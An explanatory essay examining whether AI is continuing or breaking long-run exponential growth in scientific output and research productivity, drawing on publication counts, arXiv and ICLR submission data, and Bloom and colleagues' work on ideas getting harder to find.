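# Is AI progress a continuation of long-run growth in science, or a break from it?

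## What would count as a continuation and what as a break

Scientific research has grown roughly exponentially for more than a century, with the numbers of papers and researchers each rising by a fairly steady percentage a year. Average income per person in the United States has also grown exponentially, by about 2% a year since 1870. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, income follows a straight line so closely that the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the fit remarkable. Growth economists attribute most of the rise in income to better technology, and better technology to research.

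Technology has not improved faster and faster, even though the amount of research keeps doubling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, conclude that research effort is rising while each unit of it yields less. *Science is getting harder* draws a similar conclusion about science from several indicators, but leaves open whether technological progress has slowed or has only become harder to sustain.

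AI systems now write papers, prove theorems and do part of the work of building their successors. They may continue the long-run trend in science, raise its level once, or change its growth rate. People who disagree about which will happen are often talking about different quantities, so those quantities need defining before evidence can settle the disagreement.

### Output, input and productivity

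Research output can be counted as papers, patents, discoveries or improvements in technology, and one count can rise while another doesn't. Even counts of papers depend on the method. If four scientists who each write one paper a year alone start putting all four names on every paper, each will have four papers a year to their name, but the world will have no more papers than before. Using a large set of preprints (papers posted before peer review), Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that whether established authors seemed to have become more productive depended on whether he gave every author full credit for a paper or split the credit among them. The number of papers can also grow without a matching growth in discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor worry, in an essay summarised in the forum post *How AI could slow scientific progress*, that AI might widen the gap between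 the volume of scientific output and the number of real breakthroughs.

Research input is the people, money, equipment and computing that go into research. Economists add these up by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and they call the result the number of *effective researchers*. If a skilled worker earns $150,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $30 million a year has 200 effective researchers, whether it employs 200 people or employs 80 and spends the rest on microscopes.

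Economists have no obvious way to count the technology of a whole economy, so they use *total factor productivity* (TFP), the economic output that a combined unit of labour and capital yields. They calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1%, and the stock of machines and buildings grows 4%. If labour earns two-thirds of all income and capital one-third, the inputs weighted by those shares have grown 2%, so TFP has grown 1%. That remainder includes better technology, but also everything else that the measures of labour and capital miss, including better management and measurement errors. TFP also differs from income per person, which rises when workers get more machines.

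*Research productivity* ties output to input. It is the growth rate of a technology, or of TFP, divided by the number of effective researchers. Turned round, the definition becomes an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

If a technology improves 4% a year with 1,000 effective researchers, and twenty years later still improves 4% a year with 2,000, research productivity has halved.

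Whether that is bad news depends on the benchmark. A note in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why the benchmark should be percentage growth per researcher. In the example, the technology is about 2.2 times as good after twenty years at 4%, so a 4% improvement is a bigger step than it was at the start. In absolute terms, each researcher achieves about 10% more than before. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, goes further and argues that constant progress from exponentially growing input "ought to be our null hypothesis". If psychology's ten founders in one generation made ten discoveries worth a page in the textbook, nobody would expect the field's hundred thousand experimenters today to make a hundred thousand.

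Both objections count against the idea that scientists have become lazier or less intelligent, which a fall in research productivity does not establish. They weaken the forecast less, because the trend is one of percentage growth. If keeping that growth steady takes ever more research input, someone has to supply it, whether or not the researchers have changed.

AI can enter the identity as research input or as research productivity, depending mostly on its price. If the laboratory above spends another $1.5 million a year on AI services, it has by definition gained ten effective researchers. If the services do the work of ten people, AI has only added input, and research productivity is unchanged. If they do the work of a hundred, output rises much more than measured input, and the difference counts as higher research productivity. The claims that "AI raises research productivity" and that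 "AI adds researchers" may therefore describe the same AI systems.

### Four possible outcomes

In the least dramatic case, AI is the next input that keeps growth at its old rate. Suppose research productivity falls 4% a year. The number of effective researchers then has to grow about 4.2% a year to hold technological growth constant, and if it stops growing, the growth rate halves in 17 years. AI could make up the shortfall in research effort. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but the slides of a talk under the same title also set out a "business as usual" scenario, in which AI is the latest in a line of technologies that includes electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. The earlier technologies did not lift American growth above 2%, but they may have kept it from slowing.

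AI could matter a great deal even if the growth rate stays flat like this, because a technology's importance depends on what would have happened without it, which a chart of past growth can't show. If growth would have dropped to 1% a year without AI but stays at 2% with it, people will be 64% richer after fifty years than they would otherwise have been. The Jones article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that many older inventions also automated some of the work of finding new ideas. So helping with research does not by itself make AI different in kind from those inventions. The same blog post raises the possibility that gains in health will matter more to people than any effect of AI on economic growth.

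(There is a catch. Anyone can credit any famous invention with having prevented a slowdown, and a straight line will never refute them. The reading needs separate evidence that growth was about to fall, which is one reason why research productivity matters so much to this debate.)

A *level shift* is a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity growth rose while the bulb spread and fell back to its old rate once everybody had one, leaving output per hour permanently higher. In research, automating part of the job produces a level shift. If a project needs five months of analysis and five months of experiments, making the analysis instantaneous lets the laboratory finish twice as many projects a year. Improving the analysis further does not increase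 that number, because the experiments have become the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the speed of the whole when other steps become faster. Jones calls such steps "weak links" and gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly for people who must still decide which matrix to invert.

In a *growth-rate shift*, the yearly percentage itself goes up and stays up. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, illustrates the difference. A company that needs fewer copywriters for the same advertisements has raised its productivity once, while tools that help people invent new things could raise the rate at which productivity grows. A growth-rate shift could also come from a series of level shifts that doesn't run out. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues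 (2026) name two kinds of technology with long-lasting effects on growth. General purpose technologies spread widely, keep improving and set off further inventions. Inventions in the method of invention, such as the compound microscope, make research itself more efficient. Long-lasting effects are not necessarily permanent, though. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the features of both kinds, but in their earlier paper they expected it to raise the *level* of productivity, with a contribution to growth that depends on how fast the economy reaches that level.

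The gap between a level shift and a growth-rate shift can be very large. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl compare figures from two economists. Daron Acemoglu put the total gain in TFP from AI at no more than 0.55% over ten years. Jones, in a thought experiment rather than a forecast, supposed that AI might bring growth of perhaps 10% a year, which would make an economy 2.6 times as large over the same period.

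*Accelerating growth* is growth whose yearly percentage rate keeps rising. It requires a feedback loop in which better AI produces more ideas, some of which make AI better still. The strength of this loop depends on the idea production function, economists' equation for how research input and existing technology together determine the next improvement. Jones's simulations include both the feedback loop and the bottlenecks, and he sums them up by saying that growth could explode, but slowly.

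Of these, a growth-rate shift and accelerating growth are full breaks with the past. A level shift is a partial break, because the series jumps but then grows at its old rate. Each verdict applies only to the series examined. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, a growth rate of a little over 40% a year for half a century, while American incomes kept growing at 2% a year.

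### The arithmetic of growth rates

A series that grows 4% a year doubles in about 17.7 years, while one that grows 8% a year doubles in about 9. Over a century, the first multiplies by about 50 and the second by about 2,200.

AI enthusiasts sometimes speak of a century of progress in a decade, but the growth rate this implies depends on which series they mean. A series that used to grow 4% a year would grow by a factor of 50 in a century. Doing that in ten years takes growth of 48% a year, because each year must match ten years of the old growth. A series that used to grow 2% a year, such as American income per person, would grow by a factor of only about 7 in a century, so it would need growth of 22% a year.

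Suppose AI gives a field a one-time 50% gain in output, spread over three years, on top of its usual 4% annual growth. Output would grow about 19% a year during that period. An observer with only those three years of data couldn't tell this from a lasting jump to 19% growth. After ten years, though, output would be 2.2 times its starting level with the one-time gain and 5.7 times with lasting 19% growth.

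Early data can also mislead in the other direction. The series below are invented, and each starts at 100 after a long period of 4% growth.

| What happens from year 0 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 4% | 112 | 148 | 324 |
| Level shift: an extra 50% over three years, then 4% again | 169 | 222 | 487 |
| Growth-rate shift: 8% from now on | 126 | 216 | 1,006 |
| Accelerating growth: 4% at first, the rate itself rising by a tenth each year | 114 | 185 | about 29,000 |

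After three years the level shift is well ahead, and the accelerating series sits so close to the unchanged one that ordinary noise would hide the difference. By year 30 the level shift, the growth-rate shift and the accelerating series have swapped into the reverse order. (Nobody should take the 29,000 literally. A growth rate that keeps rising must run into some limit, and where the limit lies is a large part of the argument over AI.)

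Slow adoption makes a one-time gain harder to tell from a change in the growth rate. If the same 50% gain is spread over twenty years, growth runs at about 6.1% for two decades, and anybody living through it would call that a new growth rate. Such slow adoption is plausible, since on Jones's account electricity and computers changed the economy over about fifty years. Current statistics are ambiguous in the same way. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president observes that American productivity growth has largely recovered since the pandemic and that many people expect it to stay high. He sees what AI can do for a business but is less sure how it affects aggregate productivity growth, now or later.

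A few more years of data from a single series will therefore not settle whether AI progress is a continuation or a break. It also helps to look at which steps of research AI speeds up, what then becomes the bottleneck, and whether the improvements feed back into AI itself. The available kinds of evidence measure different things.

| Kind of evidence | Quantity it measures |
|---|---|
| Counts of papers and researchers | Output as papers; input as people |
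| Studies of industries and of the whole economy | Research productivity |
| Citation measures for papers and patents | How later work uses a piece of output |
| Expert judgements, lists of a field's great works, and careers | Output as important discoveries; the age at which people make them |
| Growth models | No direct measurement: the growth that follows from assumptions about input and research productivity |
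| Publication records and surveys of scientists who use AI | Output as papers per scientist; time saved, by the scientists' own account |
| AI results in mathematics and the laboratory | Output as single discoveries |
| Records of AI development | Input as computing and staff; output as improvements in one technology |
| Economic statistics and forecasts | TFP, output per hour and income per person; what forecasters expect of them |

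## Long-run growth in the number of papers and researchers

Counts of scientific papers go back to 1665, when the first journals appeared. The number of manuscripts has jumped since 2024, which is one of AI's clearest effects so far. How unusual the jump is depends on how steady growth was before it.

### Price's exponential and its ceiling

The physicist and historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the counting systematic. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, plotted the running total of entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. Between the world wars, the total grew exponentially, doubling every ten or eleven years. In one branch of mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices, he found that the total doubled every 11.8 years from about 1760 to 1880, after which the field added a roughly constant number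 of papers a year. Price thought this happened because a field at the research front draws newcomers in proportion to the work already going on there, while a field no longer at the front keeps a constant number of researchers.

He later extended the claim to science as a whole. According to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), he concluded in 1961 that the number of journals doubled every fifteen years, which makes a factor of ten every half-century. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, added a mechanism. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper needs about twelve citations to earlier work, so each year the existing papers give rise to about a twelfth of their number in new ones. That is growth of 8% a year. (It is closer to bookkeeping than to an explanation, since it takes the length of reference lists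 as given.)

Price argued in his 1963 book, reissued as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, that science would follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts as an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The growth rate on such a curve falls as the ceiling nears, and is half its original value at half the ceiling. Science had grown by a factor of about 100,000 in three centuries. Price wrote that another factor of 100 would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). At a doubling every 10 to 15 years, that hundredfold growth would take 66 to 100 years, so Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

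Price was bolder about dates in his 1965 paper. He thought growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. The bend in a logistic curve takes roughly three doubling times, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995.

Growth did not break down. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, estimate that mainstream journals in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine published about 3.5 million papers a year by 2020. They attribute the growth to the worldwide spread of higher education, which gave science a growing supply of trained people and thousands of universities that expected them to publish. Price partly anticipated this in the same 1965 paper, which allowed that developing countries might keep the world total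 doubling at its usual rate while growth stalled in the leading countries.

Price's argument that the number of scientists cannot outgrow the population forever still holds. The limits he identified were people and money, and the spread of universities brought more of both into science without removing those limits. AI systems that did the work of researchers would change the argument, because the number of people would no longer limit the number of researchers.

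### Seventeen years or twelve

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) made the most thorough modern count, in *Growth rates of modern science*. They combined four publication databases that go back to different dates: Dimensions to 1665, Microsoft Academic to 1800, Scopus to 1861 and Web of Science to 1900. Like Price, they counted papers cumulatively, including all those published up to a given year. A single exponential fitted to the whole period, up to 2018, gives growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years.

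They also tested Price's S-curve. It fitted worse than the plain exponential for all publications together, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. Both fitted far worse than a segmented model, in which the growth rate can change at dates chosen to fit the data. In that model, growth had four main phases.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Events of the period |
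|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | Newton's physics; the steam engine |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | Industrial Revolution |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | Two depressions and two world wars |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | Post-war expansion |

Other estimates, including those in *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) and *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor), put the doubling time at about 12 years. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. The 17-year figure includes the eighteenth century, when growth was slow, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 500-fold rise in publication between 1900 and 2015, which implies a doubling time closer to 13 years than 12. Bornmann and colleagues' own estimate for the years since 1952 is 14 years.

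Growth estimates also depend on the database. Inverse reports growth of 8% to 9% a year since 1980, a doubling every eight or nine years. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, which used Web of Science alone, found only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference between that figure and their 4.10% to the longer period of the new study. The longer period can't fully explain it, since their own rate for recent decades is higher than their long-run average. Web of Science is also more selective than the other databases, and a yearly count doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as a cumulative one.

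Estimates of recent growth range from about 3% to 9% a year, and all were made before language models could have affected the numbers much. Comparing a high estimate from one database with a low one from another will show a false break in the trend.

A cumulative count of papers, like that of Bornmann and colleagues, would also make a one-time jump in yearly output look like a higher growth rate. Suppose the stock of papers grows 5% a year, and AI doubles yearly output once, after which output goes back to growing 5% a year. The stock then grows 10% in the first year and still about 7% ten years later, and its growth rate takes decades to fall back to about 5%.

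### Earlier breaks

Long-run exponential growth has thus consisted of periods with different growth rates, and the earlier changes in rate give a standard for judging any effect of AI. The growth rate nearly doubled during the Industrial Revolution and rose by 1.3 percentage points in the post-war expansion. Growth rates changed more in individual countries. British output grew 2.62% a year from 1940 to 1948, 6.80% from 1948 to 1959 and 8.65% from 1959 to 1983, before growth slowed to 6.42%.

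Price found that wars reduced the number of physics papers by more than the wartime stimulus to research increased it, and that the literature on determinants and matrices lost the equivalent of about three years between 1940 and 1945. But fewer papers didn't necessarily mean less research. Bornmann and colleagues point out that wartime scientists kept working, possibly harder than before, but kept their results secret. Some of those results may have contributed to post-war discoveries.

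The causes in the table are less certain than the rates. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the phases to historical events without testing the connection. They also mention that the technical sciences appear to have grown 22.78% a year from 1793 to 1810, which nobody has explained. That would be a 33-fold increase in 17 years. Microsoft Academic's coverage begins in 1800, in the middle of this period, so some of the apparent growth may come from a change in the records rather than in science.

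Growth in the number of scientists is a better-established cause of long-run growth. Price estimated that their number doubled every 10 to 15 years, as did the literature. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of people who have authored a paper is growing even faster than the number of papers. They add that research and development spending by the seven largest funders quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Price wrote in 1963 that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive, and Wang and Barabási repeated the claim almost sixty years later. Steady exponential growth keeps it true. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, seven out of eight scientists who have ever lived are alive at any date.

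Individual scientists did not publish faster. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière, who followed the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. The number of papers per scientist rose, but so did the number of co-authors. Adjusted for co-authorship, the publication rate had not increased overall and had mostly declined.

The photocopier and the word processor both arrived during that century, but neither visibly raised the number of papers per researcher. If AI does, the growth in papers will have a new source, even if the world total follows its earlier trend.

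### The counts since 2023

Baker and colleagues' world total ends in 2020, before the public release of ChatGPT, so the evidence for the years since that release comes from partial counts. The clearest is from arXiv, the largest repository of preprints, which received 9,869 manuscripts in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (The Insider, 2026).

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, has grown faster still. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 490 submissions in 2017. ICLR's fact sheet lists 11,603 for 2025, and ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for the 2026 conference.

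Hiemstra (2026) gave a much larger figure on Mastodon, writing that ICLR 2027, whose deadline fell in September 2026, had received 60,000 submissions. He attached a screenshot of another post, which claimed that this was more than all earlier years combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 for 2026. Given the official count, that can't be the number for one year and is presumably the running total. The 60,000 figure comes from social media, not from a count by the conference.

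| Series | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September | 9,869 (2016) | 20,569 (2024) | 10% |
| arXiv, September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 40% |
| ICLR | 490 (2017) | 11,603 (2025) | 49% |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| ICLR, unconfirmed | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | 207% |

The arXiv series breaks from its earlier trend, going from doubling in seven and a half years to doubling in two. The ICLR series is harder to interpret because it was already growing at nearly 50% a year. Price would have seen this as a field at the research front drawing in newcomers. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantively to it.

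About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review, and the organisers link many of these papers, though by no means all, to low-quality or AI-generated content. Even if this whole group were new in 2026, it would account for only half of the increase in submissions over 2025.

Both series also come from the part of science where we would most expect a jump. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, so the other sections together must have grown more slowly than the total. arXiv is also small compared with the journals. An extra 20,000 manuscripts a month is about 240,000 a year. If all of them became journal articles that nobody would otherwise have written, the world's annual output of 3.5 million would rise by 7%, less than two years of ordinary post-war growth.

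Scientific publishing was under strain well before language models. *Peer Review at Capacity*, an editor's view from 2026, cites a 2016 study of the burden of biomedical peer review, a 2021 attempt to put a price on reviewers' unpaid time, and *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), the article by Hanson and colleagues that named the problem. Language models have added to the load, and authors who use them submit more manuscripts.

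Organisations that receive manuscripts have begun to limit submissions, which will affect paper counts. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter. ICLR now allows up to 20 submissions per author, but only one from authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. If the number of papers submitted to arXiv stops growing this winter, the limit will be a more likely reason than a loss of interest in AI tools.

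Looser eligibility rules raise counts. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports 7,710 applications to the European Research Council's scheme for early-career researchers, up 60.4% in a year. The council had also widened the rules on who may apply.

### From papers to progress

The amount of effort or discovery behind a paper can change. Researchers can split one study into several papers, and arXiv's volunteer moderators report seeing more papers of this kind. Universities reward the habit when they decide whom to hire or promote, because papers are easy to count. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, thought he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. But Baker and colleagues trace "publish or perish" to nineteenth-century German universities, so this incentive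 can't by itself explain a jump after 2024.

Some papers contain no research. One publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. *MIRAI* (2026), a paper on predicting which research will have a high impact, cites work on a surge in formulaic articles, some reporting false discoveries, that all draw on a single American health survey.

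Baker and colleagues dispute that more science means worse science. They exclude journals with little quality control and find that the mainstream literature has continued to grow exponentially, with stable citation patterns. This is reasonable evidence that the long expansion was not padding, but their data end too early to show whether the same is true of the manuscripts of 2025 and 2026.

Price himself had doubts about relying on raw totals. He estimated in 1965 that about half of all papers come from a core of authors equal in number to the square root of the total. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand would write half the literature and perhaps 70 to 80 percent of what was important in it. When the total doubles, its square root grows by only 41%, so the core takes twice as long to double as science does, 20 to 30 years instead of 10 to 15. A review of Price's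 work in The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of 20 years for very good work and very good scientists. AI could therefore greatly increase the total without adding much to the core, and arXiv's complaint that a small share of authors send in many weak papers is some evidence for this.

He also conjectured that the logarithm of the number of papers measures a field's stature better than the number itself, because going from the first paper to the second is about as hard as going from the hundredth to the two-hundredth. On this measure, exponential growth in papers is progress at a constant pace, and the 500-fold rise between 1900 and 2015 is nine equal steps, each a doubling. The doubling of arXiv submissions since 2024 would be one more step, but it took two years instead of about twelve.

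## Research productivity in industries and in the whole economy

Measuring how much a given amount of research improves technology requires separate measurements of the improvement and the research behind it, so counting papers isn't enough. Bloom and colleagues measured both for computer chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the American economy as a whole. They were testing an assumption, shared by many growth models since Paul Romer's 1990 model, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If that is true, doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate.

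### From research spending to researchers

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues chose one that suits the theory. They define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, which means that a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They call this definition convenient and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

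"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. In a growing economy wages rise faster than prices, so a laboratory that employs the same 100 scientists for forty years spends more each decade even after an adjustment for inflation. If spending were adjusted only for inflation, those scientists would seem to become less productive even if they found ideas as easily as ever. Dividing by wages keeps the count at 100. It also counts a less talented recruit as less than one full researcher, provided that the recruit's pay is lower too.

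The chip example shows the whole calculation. The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year up to 2014 (continuously compounded, which means a 41% rise from one year to the next). They added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers and divided the total by the wage.

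| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip, % a year | 35 | 35 |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth divided by researchers | 35 | 1.9 |

Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 in 43 years, or about 6.8% a year, so it halved roughly every ten years. If it had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold along with the number of researchers, and transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

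The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. Many of these firms also did research unrelated to processors, and semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the factor drops to 8. One of their broader measures gives 26, and counting only Intel gives 347. The blog Nintil takes the Intel figure as a hint that some companies may have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is measured from a very small base.

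### Crops, medicine, companies and the American economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation wherever they could find data. Their 2017 working paper gives these results, among others:

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | × 18 | −6.8% |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | −9.9% |
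| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | −6.2% |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | × 9 | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | × 14 | −5.1% |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | × 24 | −7.2% |
| Sales of 469 listed companies | three decades from 1980 | × 3.8 | −11.1% |
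| TFP of the United States | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | about −5% |

Cotton is the exception, but only when research on pesticides and herbicides is included. When only seed research is counted, cotton's research productivity fell 3.4% a year.

Bloom and colleagues couldn't find medical research spending by disease, so they measured research effort by counting published papers and clinical trials, although papers are usually treated as an output of science. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006. The decline is much smaller when all cancer papers count as effort, not only trials, with research productivity falling by a factor of just 1.2 in 31 years. It had also risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field doesn't always get steadily harder.

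The US Food and Drug Administration approves a few dozen new drugs in a good year. That number has shown little trend for decades, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then more than doubled in seven years, which reduced the total fall to a factor of 5. This recovery came well before language models, so a rise in approvals per research dollar today would not by itself show that AI had caused it. A count of approvals also doesn't reflect how good the drugs are. Only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes.

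The company data are more representative than the case studies but harder to interpret, because sales grow for many reasons besides research, and a company that grew fast when it was small will usually slow down as it matures, regardless of its research. Still, research productivity rose at only about one in eight of the 469 companies.

Research productivity could fall within every technology and yet stay constant across the whole economy if researchers kept moving on to new technologies. Steam power, for example, gave way to electricity and the combustion engine, which were followed by semiconductors and gene editing. To test this, Bloom and colleagues compared American TFP growth, decade by decade, with national spending on research and other intellectual property, which also includes software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and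 research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the increase in effort, because the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2.

Research productivity in the United States has been halving about every 13 years. Economic growth has remained exponential because research effort has also grown exponentially, and the country has to keep doubling that effort every 13 years to hold its growth rate. Some of the extra researchers presumably duplicate one another's work, but Bloom and colleagues point out that even after halving the estimated growth of research effort to allow for this, research productivity still clearly declines.

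Research productivity can fall quickly even in a field that isn't nearly exhausted. For each 1% of progress, chips lost only about 0.2% of their research productivity, while the American economy lost more than 3%. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because transistor counts rose so fast and the industry kept expanding its research, which demand for better chips made worthwhile.

### Percentages or absolute gains

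Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism of these results in an online essay, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object that the conclusion depends on how much each idea is assumed to add. Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose by a factor of about 64,000 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The increase is so large because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

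They illustrate the point with a hypothetical data series for wheat, in which the number of researchers stays constant and the growth rate falls slightly every year.

| Year | Yield, bushels per acre | Growth that year | Gain that year, bushels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 172 | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| 2010 | 270 | 2.0% | 5.4 |

Over forty years, the researchers' productivity has fallen by a third when measured by the growth rate, but risen by 80% when measured in bushels.

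Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching between the two kinds of measure. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips, crops and the economy in percentages, but progress in medicine in years of life, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. If they define an idea to fit the historical pattern, measured output will look steady in every case, and research productivity must fall wherever the number of researchers rises. Bloom and colleagues do use both kinds of measure, and the medical figures aren't comparable with the others.

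In 2022, the economist Thomas Philippon generalized the absolute view in his theory of additive growth, in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Guzey and colleagues see the same pattern in Bloom and colleagues' own data, where American TFP from 1950 to 2014 and the yields of all four crops look like straight lines.

But a straight line means the same absolute gain every year, and American research effort grew several-fold over those decades, so the gain per researcher fell in absolute terms too. The same is true of corn, where research effort grew at least fivefold while the number of extra bushels a year stayed roughly the same. The drug measure was already an absolute count of approvals. In the invented wheat series, the conclusion changes only because the number of researchers stays constant, whereas it grew in all the real cases.

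Chips are the real-world case where measuring absolute rather than proportional growth reverses the result, and there the absolute measure seems less sensible. Another 3,500 transistors would have doubled the number on a 1973 processor but would make no noticeable difference to a modern chip.

In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues print in full, Bloom and colleagues argue similarly that if even linear growth takes exponentially growing research, exponential growth must be harder still. They also concede that ideas have no natural unit. Their result is therefore about the research needed to sustain a growth rate, not how clever or original the ideas are. They did, however, write an article for managers about "unique, original, and untapped ideas" becoming more expensive to find, and Guzey and colleagues are right to complain that nothing in the data supports that.

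### How far the numbers can be wrong

Guzey and colleagues try to show that even the factor of 18 for chips could disappear. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces it to 8, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half the remaining work went into solar cells, sensors and other uses, the factor would fall to 4. If the best engineers also left for software companies, and the average researcher therefore had a quarter as many ideas, it would fall to 1, which means no increase. And if older, more bureaucratic firms also make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, ideas would have become easier to find.

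They don't believe this result and present it as a robustness test. Only the first step rests on measurement. The last step also concerns why research productivity fell, not whether it did. A firm that needs twice as many researchers for the same improvement has lower research productivity whether discoveries have become harder or its management has become worse. The cause does matter for the remedy, since better management could reverse a decline that poor management caused. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, that established firms may be turning to "defensive" research to protect their market position, but their figures don't identify causes. New researchers may also need to learn more before they can contribute.

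The criticism of TFP is more serious, because the argument about the whole economy depends on TFP. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew 16%, and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. It is hard to believe that either country's technology got worse. TFP also leaves out most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy.

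These examples show that TFP is an unreliable measure of invention over a year or even a decade. But the error would have to be enormous to overturn the long-run finding that research productivity has fallen. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so if research productivity had stayed constant, growth would now be 23 times as fast as it was then. Even if growth in the 1930s was only 1% a year, it would now have to be 23%. Guzey and colleagues ask readers whether they would rather have a salary of $200,000 without the internet or $100,000 with it, and suspect that many would keep the internet. If so, the internet is worth as much to those people as a doubling of income. Spread over the thirty years in which the internet arrived, a doubling would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. That would be a huge correction by the standards of economic statistics, but research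 productivity would still have fallen, though by less.

Bloom and colleagues identify another gap in their argument. All the growth in research may have gone into improving existing products, while a small, constant number of people invent new ones as productively as ever. They consider this possible but unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the number of such inventors stays constant as the population grows.

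### Less able researchers

The average ability of researchers may also have fallen as their number grew. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the measured decline in research productivity to this. If the people best suited to research enter it first, each expansion lowers average ability, and productivity per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find.

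No direct record of researchers' ability going back decades exists, so one study infers it from earnings. In its model, people choose between research and other work according to which pays them better, given their mix of talents. The size of each sector and the spread of earnings within it then indicate how able its workers are. The study concludes that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

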